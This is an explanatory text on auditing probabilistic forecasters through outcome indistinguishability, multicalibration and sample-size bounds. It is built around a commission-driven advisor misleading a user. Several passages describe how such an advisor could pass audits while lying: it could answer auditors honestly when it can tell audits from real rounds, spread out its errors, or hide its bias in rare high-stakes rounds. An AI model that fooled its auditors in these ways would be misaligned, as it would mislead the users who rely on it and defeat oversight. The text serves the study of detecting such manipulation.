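A test must accept real and simulated outcomes about equally often, but that rate can be high or low. For example, a test could look at the gap in survival rates between two groups of patients. The gap may be large, and the forecasts only have to reproduce it. Calibration tests in the forecasting literature differ because a truthful forecaster has to pass them with high probability.

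Let $A_t(1)$ and $A_t(0)$ be the test's verdicts on round $t$ with a success and with a failure, and let $q_t$ be the true probability of success. The test accepts the real outcome with probability $q_tA_t(1)+(1-q_t)A_t(0)$. For a simulated outcome, $p_t$ takes the place of $q_t$. Subtracting and averaging over $T$ rounds gives

$$\text{advantage}=\Bigl|\frac1T\sum_t (q_t-p_t)\,\bigl(A_t(1)-A_t(0)\bigr)\Bigr|.$$

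The test multiplies each forecast error by 1, −1 or 0 and averages the results. The multiplier is 0 in any round where the verdict would be the same for success and failure.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years. They define four versions of the requirement, according to what the board can examine:

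- With *no access*, the board has only the patients' files and the outcomes, real or simulated.
- With *sample access*, it also has the program's forecast for each of these patients.
- With *oracle access*, it can ask the program for a forecast on any patient, including invented ones.
- With *code access*, it can read the program itself.

Outcome indistinguishability with no access corresponds to *multiaccuracy*, which requires the average forecast in every group to be within $\alpha$ of the group's average true probability. To check a group $S$, the auditor runs a test that accepts if the round is in $S$ and ended in success. The factor $A_t(1)-A_t(0)$ is then 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. If the group contains a share $\gamma$ of all rounds, the advantage is $\gamma$ times the size of the group's bias.

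The argument also works in reverse. Any test defines two groups of rounds, those it would accept if the outcome were a success and those it would accept if the outcome were a failure. The test's advantage is at most the sum of the biases in these two groups, so limiting each bias to $\varepsilon/2$ keeps the advantage to at most $\varepsilon$.

Sample access corresponds to multicalibration. The auditor can now use a test that accepts if the round is in $S$, ended in success and had a forecast of $v$. This test measures the bias at one forecast value within one group. Dwork and colleagues prove the correspondence in both directions for forecasts rounded to a fixed grid, with some loss in the tolerances.

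Multiaccuracy is much weaker because errors at different forecast values can cancel. In the contract example, the advisor could forecast 0.4 in 75 of the 100 high-stakes rounds and 0 in the other 25. The average forecast, 0.3, is correct for the group, but the user approves 75 bad purchases and loses 750.

The earlier requirements now differ only in their tests. Each test below rejects every failure and accepts a success if the stated condition holds. The last column gives each test's advantage against the advisor that forecasts 0.5 in each of 100 high-stakes and 200 routine rounds.

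| Requirement | Condition for accepting a success | Access needed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | forecast is 0.5 | sample | 0 |
| Decision calibration | forecast is at least 0.4 | sample | 0 |
| Multiaccuracy | 100 contracts on offer | none | 0.002 |
| Multicalibration | 100 contracts and forecast is 0.5 | sample | 0.002 |
| Action and stakes | 100 contracts and forecast is at least 0.4 | sample | 0.002 |

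Expected calibration error fits the same scheme. Gopalan and Hu show that it equals the largest advantage an auditor can get by weighting each error by a function of the forecast that takes values between −1 and 1.

An auditor can use any program that returns a verdict as a test, so a test can combine the seller's history, the time of day and the forecast's distance from 0.4. The auditor could also train a model on half of the record to predict where the forecasts are too high, then use it as a test on the other half. With sample access, any such test still amounts to checking calibration on some groups, but nobody has to list the groups by hand.

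### Tests based on the user's payoffs

Users may care less about particular groups than about whether they would earn more by ignoring the advice. In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) build tests for this. Each test computes how much more a rival decision rule, using only the details on record, would have earned than following the advice. The test outputs this amount of money instead of a verdict, and the average amount must be nearly the same for real and simulated outcomes.

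In the simulated record, the forecasts are the true probabilities, so no rival rule can beat the best response to them. Passing these tests to within $\varepsilon$ means that the average in the real record is within $\varepsilon$ of the simulated one, which guarantees that the advice earns at most $\varepsilon$ less per round than any rule in the class.

Their payoffs depend only on the action and the outcome, but the stakes are on record, so a test can multiply those payoffs by the stakes. For example, a test can use the rule "decline whenever there are 100 contracts, and otherwise approve". For the advisor that pools 300 rounds, this rule earns 0.1 less per round than following the advice on the simulated record, but 0.1 more on the real record. The test's advantage is therefore 0.2 per round, or 2,000 over the whole record. The same test detects the advisor that always forecasts 0.597,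 which ordinary regret misses.

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that these payoff tests imply a form of calibration combined with multiaccuracy. The result requires that the user have a neutral action, one that has the same payoff whatever happens, and that "always take the neutral action" be among the rival rules. For the contract user, the neutral action is declining. The test against "always decline" compares the payoff the forecasts imply with the payoff the user gets. Zhao and colleagues used the same comparison to define decision calibration.

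Checking only whether the user earns enough by following the advice is much less demanding. Casacuberta and colleagues show that a forecaster can do about as well as every rival rule, for a wide range of payoffs at once, even if its average forecast is wrong by a quarter. For example, suppose an advisor forecasts 0.4 in the routine rounds and 0.3 in the high-stakes ones. The contract user takes the right action every time and earns the full 1,980, although the routine forecasts are 0.2 too low. The payoff tests would reject this advisor because its forecasts imply that the user will earn nothing.

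### Asking the advisor about other cases

With oracle access, the auditor can change a detail of a case and see how the forecast responds. The earlier advisor privately knows which high-stakes contracts have a success probability of 0.5 and which have 0.1. It forecasts about 0.403 for all 66 contracts, of which 50 are good and 16 are bad. If the good and bad contracts look alike on record, no test with sample access can separate them. But suppose the advisor is honest about small purchases, which earn it little commission. The auditor can then ask for a forecast on the same deal with only one contract on offer, and the advisor will forecast 0.5 for good deals and 0.1 for bad ones. A test that accepts a success when the small-purchase forecast is below 0.4 picks out the 16 bad deals, where the high-stakes forecast is 0.3 too high.

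The test has to use the outcome as well as the two forecasts. If it only checked whether the forecasts differed, it would return the same result on real and simulated outcomes, so its advantage would be zero. The forecasts might also differ for a legitimate reason, since large offers can be worse deals than small ones.

An advisor that expected the question could answer 0.403 for the small purchase too. The definition also assumes a fixed forecasting function, which gives an auditor the same answer it would give in a real round. An advisor that can tell audits from real rounds could answer the auditor honestly and mislead the user.

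Dwork and colleagues show that queries add power only if the auditor chooses them after seeing the case. If the auditor makes all the queries in advance and keeps a $t$-bit summary, $2^t$ sample-access tests, one for each possible summary, can replace each original test.

Queries can also help an auditor check answers that it could not work out alone. Dwork and colleagues show this with counting *cliques*, which are sets of points in a network that are all linked to each other. As far as anyone knows, counting cliques of size $k$ takes much longer as $k$ grows. But an auditor can get the count for size $k$ with little work by asking the advisor how many cliques of size $k-1$ there are among each point's neighbours, adding up the answers and dividing by $k$. By starting with small cliques, the auditor can check the advisor's answers one size at a time.

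Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those used in courts, should at least be able to query the programs. The same construction shows that passing some fast tests with oracle access takes far more computation than running them, assuming that counting cliques is as hard as it seems. An honest advisor with limited computing power could fail these tests, so failing doesn't prove dishonesty. Sample access doesn't have this problem, since the computation needed to pass grows only in proportion to that of the tests, for a given tolerance.

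### Why rare rounds escape the tolerance

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ applies to all rounds together, however few of them a test concerns. If the outcome affects a test's verdict in only a share $\gamma$ of rounds, its advantage can't exceed $\gamma$. The high-stakes rounds have $\gamma=0.01$, so a bias of 0.2 gives an advantage of

$$0.01\times 0.2=0.002.$$

The manipulation passes at any tolerance of 0.002 or more. At a tolerance of 0.01, the advisor could pass even while forecasting certain success in every high-stakes round, since a bias of 0.7 gives an advantage of only 0.007. More tests or more auditor access doesn't help, because the limit holds for every test that concerns only these rounds.

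In *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) give the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise obstructions on the road. If its error rate is 1%, those errors might all be missed vehicles rather than missed leaves. They suggest a test that accepts when the image contains a large obstruction and the outcome is 1. This test covers the right cases, but if large obstructions appear in fewer than 1% of images, its advantage stays below 0.01 however bad the forecasts are.

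The same weakness lets an advisor spread out its errors. Dwork and colleagues point out that a forecaster could assign each case one of many values at random. With 100 evenly spaced values, each appears in about 1% of the contract rounds, so a test of any single value has an advantage below 0.01. A test that combines values has a larger advantage. Among rounds with a forecast of at least 0.8, the average forecast is about 0.9 but the success rate is still 0.597, so the advantage is about 0.06.

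### Scaling the tolerance to the group

Since the advantage is $\gamma$ times the bias, an auditor who wants to limit the bias in a group to $\alpha$ has to set

$$\varepsilon=\alpha\gamma.$$

Dwork and colleagues use this scaling to derive multiaccuracy from the no-access tests. To keep the bias in the high-stakes group to at most 0.05, the tolerance must be 0.0005, which is about the typical chance error in a record of this length.

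Testing every forecast value separately requires an even smaller tolerance, because each value may cover only part of the group. To guarantee multicalibration with forecasts rounded to $m$ values, Dwork and colleagues use $\varepsilon=\alpha^2\gamma/m$. With ten values and $\alpha=0.05$, that is 0.0000025. The action-and-stakes test avoids this. The user's loss from approving high-stakes purchases is at most the stakes times the total error in those rounds, and the total error is at most $\varepsilon T$. The loss is therefore at most

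$$s\,\varepsilon\,T=100\times 0.0005\times 10{,}000=500.$$

The auditor can get the same result by conditioning, which means comparing real and simulated outcomes only within the group. *Panprediction* (2025) states its version of the requirement this way, comparing losses separately for each group. In the contract example, the advantage within the high-stakes group is the full 0.2, and a tolerance of 0.05 there is equivalent to 0.0005 overall.

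Conditioning on the stakes is better than conditioning on the action, because the advisor influences how often the user approves. If an advisor gets only one high-stakes purchase approved with a forecast of 0.5, the bias among approved high-stakes rounds is 0.2, the same as after 100 such approvals. But the user loses 10 instead of 1,000, and one outcome is hardly any evidence. Over the whole high-stakes group, the advantage of the action-and-stakes test would be only 0.002.

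Another option is to pick rounds with probability proportional to their stakes, which doesn't require a cutoff for what counts as high-stakes. The 100 high-stakes rounds then make up about half of what the tests examine, and a bias of 0.2 gives an advantage of about 0.1. The loss from approving high-stakes purchases is at most $\varepsilon$ times the total stakes of 19,900, so a tolerance of 0.025 limits it to about 500.

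Dwork and colleagues also define tests that examine many rounds at once. One test could count the successes in the 100 high-stakes rounds and accept the record if there are 40 or fewer. It would accept the real record about 99% of the time, but a record simulated from forecasts of 0.5 only about 3% of the time. An advantage of 0.002 on a single round becomes 0.96 on the whole record. In general, Dwork and colleagues show that the advantage over $m$ rounds can be up to $m$ times the single-round tolerance. A single-round tolerance of 0.002 therefore gives no guarantee about what an auditor could detect in 10,000 rounds.

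### Advisors stronger than the tests

Dwork and colleagues describe forecasts that pass the tests as a model of the world that nobody can efficiently refute by observation. More precisely, no test in the class can use the information on record to distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated from the forecasts with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$. The forecasts may still be far from the true probabilities.

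Suppose that half of the 100 high-stakes contracts are certain to succeed and the other half are certain to fail. The details on record determine which is which, but working it out takes more computation than any of the user's tests can do. An advisor that has worked it out can still forecast 0.5 every time and pass, because no test in the class can find a group where this forecast is noticeably wrong. The user then approves all 100 purchases, gaining 60 on each success and losing 40 on each failure, for a total of 1,000. With honest advice, the user would have approved only the 50 that succeed and earned 3,000.

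As with multicalibration, the user is no worse off than without an advisor, but the definition doesn't require the advisor to share what it has worked out.

A stricter requirement would compare the advisor's forecasts directly with the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues show that when outcomes are nearly certain in advance, even one simple test of this kind would force the forecasts close to the truth. The test rejects with probability equal to the distance between the forecast and the outcome. But nobody can run it, because it also needs the true probabilities.

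The advisor may instead have information that the record lacks. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. If the auditor later obtains a relevant feature, it can add tests that use the feature and correct the forecasts wherever a test's advantage exceeds $\varepsilon$. As with the multicalibration algorithm, this takes a limited number of corrections, here at most $4/(3\varepsilon^2)$, or about 13,000 at a tolerance of 0.01. But at that tolerance, a feature that matters only in the 100 high-stakes rounds would never lead to a correction unless the auditor tested those rounds separately or gave them more weight.

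## How many rounds the checks need

A user needs a few hundred outcomes from a group of rounds to audit an advisor on that group. Producing calibrated forecasts from a past record can take far more outcomes, especially with many groups. Even the best method for correcting forecasts as they arrive makes errors while it is still learning.

### Auditing one group

Suppose the advisor is honest in $n$ high-stakes rounds, so that each forecast equals the true probability. The errors $p_t-y_t$ then have mean zero, and each has a range of length 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of such errors, gives

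$$\Pr\bigl[\,|\text{bias}|\ge a\,\bigr]\le 2e^{-2na^2}.$$

This holds even if the forecasts and true probabilities depend on earlier rounds, as long as the user fixes $n$ in advance. Let $\delta$ be the risk of wrongly accusing an honest advisor that the user is willing to take. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $a$ gives the tolerance

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

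At $\delta=0.01$ the tolerance is 0.51 for 10 rounds, 0.16 for 100 and 0.05 for 1,000.

In the contract example, the smallest lie that changes the user's decision is a forecast of 0.4 when the truth is 0.3, a bias of 0.1. The tolerance gets down to 0.1 at

$$n=\frac{\ln 200}{2\times 0.1^2}\approx 265$$

high-stakes rounds. If one round in a hundred is high-stakes, that takes a record of 26,500 rounds, and an advisor that lied throughout would have cost the user 2,650 by then. The stakes don't appear in the formula. With 1,000 contracts per high-stakes round instead of 100, the user would still need 265 of them and would lose ten times as much while waiting.

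A user who runs $K$ tests and wants a total false-alarm risk of $\delta$ can allow each test a risk of $\delta/K$. For 1,000 tests, this raises the requirement from 265 rounds to 611, and every further factor of 1,000 adds about 345 more. Testing many more groups therefore adds relatively few rounds to the requirement, provided that each group has enough rounds of its own. Checking the record after every high-stakes round also counts as running many tests. Treating each check as a separate test raises the requirement from 265 rounds to about 580.

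### Exact tests and power

The figure of 265 is too low in one respect, because a test with a tolerance of 0.1 catches a bias of exactly 0.1 only about half the time. Chance pushes the measured bias below 0.1 as often as above it. The figure is also too high in another respect, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible distribution of errors.

An exact binomial test needs fewer rounds. If the advisor forecast 0.4 every time, the user can calculate the chance of seeing so few successes if the true probability were 0.4, and reject the advisor if that chance is below 1%. This version detects only forecasts that are too high, which is what the user fears from an advisor on commission. The table gives the approximate number of high-stakes rounds needed to catch a forecast of 0.4 when the true probability is 0.3.

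| Test | Chance of catching the lie | Rounds for a single test | Rounds for 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 50% | 265 | 611 |
| Hoeffding | 90% | 490 | 935 |
| Exact binomial | 50% | 135 | 440 |
| Exact binomial | 90% | 300 | 720 |

With only 100 high-stakes rounds, the exact test rejects the advisor if 28 or fewer end in success, which happens 38% of the time when the true probability is 0.3. The Hoeffding tolerance requires 23 or fewer successes, so it catches the lie only 8% of the time. If the advisor exaggerates more and forecasts 0.5, the exact test catches it about 95% of the time.

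With ten rounds, the exact test rejects a forecast of 0.4 only if all ten contracts fail, which has a probability of about 3%. The Hoeffding test can't reject it, because even ten failures give a bias of 0.4, which is below the tolerance of 0.51.

### Looking for a small gap in a large record

A user might hope to make up for the shortage of high-stakes rounds by using the whole record. But an advisor that forecasts 0.5 in the high-stakes rounds and tells the truth elsewhere has a bias of only 0.002 over all rounds. To detect a gap that small by comparing the overall average forecast with the overall average outcome, the user needs

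$$\frac{\ln 200}{2\times 0.002^2}\approx 662{,}000\text{ rounds}.$$

The bias within the high-stakes group is 0.2, and 67 high-stakes rounds are enough to detect it. A record of about 6,700 rounds contains that many.

For a bias of $b$ in a share $\gamma$ of the rounds, the two requirements, both in total rounds, are

$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\gamma^2b^2}\ \text{(whole record)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\gamma b^2}\ \text{(within the group)}.$$

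Testing the whole record therefore takes $1/\gamma$ times as many rounds, because the routine rounds provide no evidence of this lie but still add chance errors to the average.

Routine outcomes do not affect a distinguisher that accepts only successes in high-stakes rounds. But an auditor who applies the general Hoeffding bound to its acceptance rate over all rounds still gets the same inflated number of required rounds, because the bound allows for noise in every round. The auditor can avoid this by conditioning on the high-stakes group or by using a bound that accounts for the small variance.

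### Unequal stakes and effective sample size

When stakes vary continuously, the user may prefer to weight each error by its stakes and compute

$$\frac{\sum_t s_t\,(p_t-y_t)}{\sum_t s_t}.$$

If every outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, an honest advisor's weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum_t s_t^2/(\sum_t s_t)^2$. An unweighted average over $n$ rounds has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two are equal when $n$ is

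$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_t s_t\bigr)^2}{\sum_t s_t^2},$$

which is the *effective sample size*. It also takes the place of $n$ in the Hoeffding tolerance.

In the contract example, the stakes add up to 19,900 and their squares to 1,009,900, so the 10,000 rounds have an effective sample size of about 392. The tolerance for the weighted bias is then 0.082.

Weighting rounds by their stakes doesn't help the user catch a lie confined to the high-stakes rounds, because it shrinks the bias while also raising the effective number of rounds from 100 to 392. The high-stakes rounds carry only about half of the stakes, so a lie of 0.1 in those rounds gives a weighted bias of only 0.05. Detecting half the bias takes four times as many rounds, so the 392 effective rounds detect this lie about as well as 99 high-stakes rounds tested on their own.

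Suppose next that one round carries half the stakes and thousands of small rounds carry the rest. The effective sample size is then about 4 and the tolerance is 0.81, so the user would have to tolerate almost any forecast. More generally, if one round carries a share $w$ of the stakes, the effective sample size can't exceed $1/w^2$, however many small rounds the record contains. For example, a round with a tenth of the stakes limits the effective sample size to 100.

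### Auditing many groups and forecasts

So far the user has audited one advisor on data that played no part in choosing it. If the user picks the advisor with the best record out of many, or fits a correction to the same data, a good record may be partly luck. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, ask how long a record must be for the observed bias to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true bias for every forecaster in a fixed collection at once. They consider only groups that contain at least a share $\gamma$ of all rounds, and only forecast values that appear in at least a share $\psi$ of a group's rounds. The number of rounds needed is about

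$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\gamma\psi},$$

multiplied by a logarithm of the number of groups and forecasters. They also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ or $\psi$.

The product $\gamma\psi$ is the share of rounds in one group with one forecast value, so under the formula each such combination needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Ignoring the logarithm, the formula gives 10,000 rounds when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and all high-stakes forecasts are equal, and 100,000 if the advisor spreads those forecasts evenly over ten values. The user can avoid the extra factor of ten by grouping the forecasts by the action they lead to.

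The original analysis by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues required about $\varepsilon^{-3}(\gamma\psi)^{-3/2}$ rounds, which is about 300 times as many in the case with ten forecast values.

An auditor may also want to estimate the multicalibration error, which is the worst miscalibration in any group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that about $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to estimate it to within $\varepsilon$ for an advisor that someone else has trained. Here $m$ is the number of forecast values the advisor uses, and $d$ is the VC dimension of the collection of groups, a measure of its richness equal to the size of the largest set of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. With $d=10$, $m=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is about 1.1 million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

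Even with enough data, the computation may not be feasible. To find the group with the largest sum of absolute biases, the auditor has to choose a group and, for each forecast value, whether to look for forecasts that are too high or too low. With $m$ forecast values, there are $2^m$ combinations of these high-or-low choices. Okoroafor proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can get within a certain constant factor of the right answer for all collections of groups. This is true even for some collections where finding the best group for one fixed combination is easy. For these collections, it is easier to train a multicalibrated forecaster than to measure how well calibrated a given one is. A faster method tries fewer than $4m$ well-chosen combinations, but its answer can be off by a factor of $\sqrt m$.

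Estimates of multicalibration error are also biased upward, like those of ECE. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) tests them on simulated data where the true probabilities are known. Even a forecaster that reports exactly those probabilities gets a positive estimated error at every sample size tested. An auditor should therefore compare an advisor's score with an honest advisor's typical score on a record of the same length, rather than with zero.

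### Learning calibrated forecasts from a past record

A user who doesn't trust the advisor can try to produce calibrated forecasts from past rounds. The results on how many rounds this takes are worst-case rates. A rate of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ means that for some groups and some distribution of outcomes, every method needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, and some method never needs many more. These rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how fast the requirement grows but don't predict how many rounds a particular user will need.

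Plain calibration to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds, because the forecaster can estimate the overall success rate and forecast it every time. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that multicalibration, with error measured as the largest group-weighted expected calibration error, takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds when the number of groups can grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, these rates give 10,000 rounds for plain calibration and one million for multicalibration.

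The $\varepsilon^{-3}$ upper bound follows from counting tests. For a single group, the sum of the absolute biases over $K$ forecast values equals the largest of $2^K$ signed sums, one for each way of assigning a plus or minus to the values. Keeping this sum small is therefore like passing $2^K$ tests at once, and since the cost of extra tests is logarithmic, it grows in proportion to $K$. A forecaster that rounds its forecasts to within about $\varepsilon$ uses around $1/\varepsilon$ values. Covering all the groups in a collection $G$ therefore takes about

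$$\frac{1/\varepsilon+\log|G|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, achieve this rate.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves the lower bound with the construction described earlier, whose groups force any multicalibrated forecaster to stay close to the true probabilities. The true probabilities form a rising staircase over about $m=1/\varepsilon$ values of a single feature, and a hidden bit for each step shifts it up or down by an amount of order $1/m$. The possible patterns of bits are chosen to differ from each other in many places, so a forecaster whose average error is well below $1/m$ reveals all the bits. Detecting a shift of $1/m$ in a success rate takes about $m^2$ observations, and there are $m$ steps, so the forecaster must have seen about $m^3$ rounds. The formal version of this last step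 uses Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can identify one possibility among many from limited information.

This argument requires the number of groups to grow as the target error shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed, the groups divide the rounds into at most $2^{|G|}$ cells, and using each cell's past success rate as the forecast takes only about $2^{|G|}\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds.

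The contract user is in this easier position, with one high-stakes cell and one routine cell. After 100 high-stakes rounds, the observed success rate will be below 0.4 about 98% of the time, so the user will usually know to decline. They can know this well before they can prove the advisor wrong, because the test of the advisor must rarely reject a truthful forecast of 0.4. But the user would need about 1,060 high-stakes rounds to be 99% sure of estimating the high-stakes success rate to within 0.05.

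A tolerance of 0.0005 limits the bias in the high-stakes group to 0.05. At that tolerance, $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is 8 billion, so the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate, applied mechanically, would suggest an absurd requirement.

### Random forecasts and weaker requirements

The earlier methods that achieved the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate gave random forecasts, so two identical rounds could get different forecasts. Fixing the random choices in advance can ruin the calibration. In an example from Noarov and Roth, one type of case always fails and another always succeeds, and the two are equally common. The forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of success to two thirds of the failures and 2/3 to the rest. It gives 2/3 to two thirds of the successes and 1/3 to the rest. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if all cases of the same type must get the same forecast, either 1/3 or 2/3, the ECE is at least 1/6.

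Their solution is to estimate a range for the true probability of each case and allow only forecasts in or near that range. The range narrows as a case recurs, so frequent cases leave little room for random choice. The choice matters less for rare cases because each has little effect on the average.

The user could also settle for a weaker requirement. *Calibrated multiaccuracy* asks for calibration over all rounds, plus the right average forecast in each group. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, show that this takes about

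$$\frac{\log|G|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{5/2}}$$

rounds if forecasts may be random. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the second term is 100,000, a tenth of the figure for multicalibration.

The improvement comes from how the method rounds its forecasts to one of $m$ values. It chooses at random between the two neighbouring values, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged. This preserves the average forecast in every group, and if the values are well spaced, the calibration errors at neighbouring values mostly cancel. The remaining error is of order $1/m^2$, whereas rounding to the nearest value can cause an error of order $1/m$. The chance error from learning is about $\sqrt{m/n}$. Balancing this against the rounding error gives $m\approx n^{1/5}$ and a total error of about $n^{-2/5}$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ requires $n\approx\varepsilon^{-5/2}$. For fixed forecasts the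 rate is worse, with a second term of $(\log|G|)^{1/3}\varepsilon^{-8/3}$.

In the contract example, the weaker requirement happens to be enough. A calibrated forecast is an average of true probabilities, so it can't be below 0.3, the lowest of them. If the high-stakes forecasts must also average 0.3, each one has to be 0.3.

That protection disappears if some routine contracts are worse than the high-stakes ones. Suppose 50 routine contracts have a success probability of 0.1. The advisor can forecast 0.4 in half of the high-stakes rounds and 0.2 in the other half. To hide the errors, it also forecasts 0.4 for 25 good routine contracts and 0.2 for the 50 bad ones. The forecasts are then calibrated overall, and the average forecast is right in both the high-stakes and the routine rounds, but the user still loses 500.

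### Large collections of groups and other tests

The multicalibration rates so far assume that the learner can go through the groups one by one. Some collections, such as all groups that a small decision tree can pick out, are too large for that. The learner can instead use an *empirical-risk oracle*, a routine that takes weighted examples and returns the group that fits them best. Ordinary machine-learning software does roughly this.

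Okoroafor gives an algorithm that needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ rounds with such an oracle, where $d$ is the VC dimension. A learner that can list the groups needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}+d\varepsilon^{-2}$. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first needs about 100 million rounds and the second about 2 million.

Learners cannot avoid the gap once $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$ if they can access the groups only through a reasonable number of oracle calls. The proof uses a huge number of random groups and a few groups that would expose a bad forecaster. For any query the learner makes, some random group fits at least as well as the revealing ones, so the oracle returns that random group. The learner then has to discover the pattern from the outcomes alone.

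If a failed purchase can cost very different amounts, a user may need more than the probability of failure. They may want to know the loss that is exceeded only 5% of the time, and also the average loss in those worst cases. The second quantity depends on the first, so the forecaster has to calibrate them together. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating $k$ linked quantities takes about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ rounds when $k$ is 2 or more. In the paper's hard case, the staircase becomes a $k$-dimensional grid of about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ points, each of which still needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ observations. Tail losses of this kind therefore take about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds, which is 10,000 at a modest $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. Forecasting a mean, variance and skewness together takes about $\varepsilon^{-5}$,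 which is 100,000 rounds at the same $\varepsilon$.

Outcome indistinguishability with a finite list of tests takes fewer rounds, because the forecaster has to pass only those tests rather than every combination of signs. Dwork and colleagues originally showed that about $\varepsilon^{-4}\log|\mathcal A|$ rounds are enough for a list $\mathcal A$. Noarov and Roth reduced this to about $\varepsilon^{-2}\log|\mathcal A|$, even for tests that use the forecast as an input. At the same tolerance of 0.0005, $\varepsilon^{-2}$ is 4 million. Learning the success rate within the group takes about $1/(\gamma\alpha^2)=40{,}000$ rounds on the same terms, where $\alpha=0.05$ is the permitted bias.

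The number of tests can also be a poor measure of their difficulty. Hu and colleagues show that when the tests use only the case and the outcome, and nothing is known about the true probabilities, the right measure is the collection's *fat-shattering dimension*. Like the VC dimension, it can be small even for an infinite collection.

The amount of data needed also depends on what the user already knows. If the user knows that one seller's contracts always fail, passing tests that cover only that seller takes no data, while passing equally complicated tests of another seller may take a lot.

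### Correcting forecasts online

For a recalibration layer that corrects forecasts as they arrive, Noarov and colleagues bound the error on any chosen set of rounds $E$, which may depend on the stakes and on the layer's own forecasts. For $d$ forecast quantities, a collection $\mathcal E$ of such sets and $T_E$ rounds in the set, the average bias is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln(d\,|\mathcal E|\,T)}{\sqrt{T_E}}.$$

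Some earlier bounds allowed a total error of order $\sqrt T$ on every set, which is about 100 for 10,000 rounds. A bound of order $\sqrt{T_E}$ allows about 10 on the 100 high-stakes rounds, ignoring the logarithm.

The logarithm matters at this scale, and the full theorem is slightly better than the simple formula. For yes-or-no sets, it limits the expected total error to a constant times

$$\ell+\sqrt{\ell\,T_E},\qquad \ell=\ln(2d\,|\mathcal E|\,T).$$

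The contract user has $d=1$ and four sets, one for each combination of action and stakes level, so $\ell\approx 11.3$. If the constant is 1 and all 100 high-stakes rounds fall into one set, the bound is about 45, which allows an average bias of 0.45 per round. Lowering that limit to 0.1 would take about 1,700 high-stakes rounds in a record of 170,000. The algorithm may do much better than the bound on an ordinary record, but 100 rounds are too few for the theorem to guarantee anything useful.

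Online multicalibration has a larger total error because the errors at different forecast values add up. If a forecaster is given every true probability and rounds it to one of $m$ values, rounding adds a total error of up to about $T/m$ over $T$ rounds. Each value is used in about $T/m$ rounds, so chance adds an error of about $\sqrt{T/m}$ per value, or $\sqrt{mT}$ in all. Choosing $m=T^{1/3}$ makes both terms equal to $T^{2/3}$. For 10,000 rounds, that gives about 22 forecast values and a total error of about 464.

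A forecaster can sometimes do better than this by misreporting. For plain calibration, the best achievable error lies between about $T^{0.544}$ and slightly less than $T^{2/3}$. For 10,000 rounds, that is between about 150 and 464, ignoring constants.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* shows that just three groups are enough to rule out any such improvement. Each round has a context $x$ equal to the true probability, and the contexts cycle through about $T^{1/3}$ evenly spaced values between 1/4 and 3/4. The groups don't overlap:

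- forecasts that are too high by at least $\eta$,
- forecasts that are too low by at least $\eta$, and
- forecasts within $\eta$ of the truth.

The margin $\eta$ is of order $T^{-1/3}$, or about 0.046 for 10,000 rounds. A forecaster that often misreports by more than this builds up a large bias in one of the first two groups, where errors all have the same sign and can't cancel. A forecaster that mostly stays close to the truth can't avoid chance errors in the last group, which add up across contexts because forecasts for different contexts are too far apart to share a value. In both cases the total error is of order $T^{2/3}$.

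Ignoring constants, the bound of 464 is more than four times the most error that 100 high-stakes rounds could contribute. So a forecaster could meet the best possible worst-case bound on total error and still give useless forecasts in all of those rounds. The bound limits bias in the high-stakes group to 0.1 only when $T^{2/3}\le 0.1\times 0.01\,T$, which takes at least a billion rounds.

The contract user doesn't have to rely on that bound, because the high-stakes group depends only on the stakes and can have its own copy of an ordinary calibration algorithm. With a fixed number of such groups, online multicalibration is at most a constant factor harder than plain calibration. For 100 high-stakes rounds, the rate $T^{2/3}$ then gives a total error of about 22 instead of 464. The average error is still 0.22 per round, more than twice the bias that changes the user's decision.

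## What a user can do when high-stakes rounds are too few to test

An advisor can be honest for years and then lie once, in the round that matters most. Suppose the contract user reaches a round with 10,000 contracts on offer and a success probability of 0.3. A single false forecast of 0.4 would cost the user 1,000 in expectation, as much as false forecasts in all 100 high-stakes rounds.

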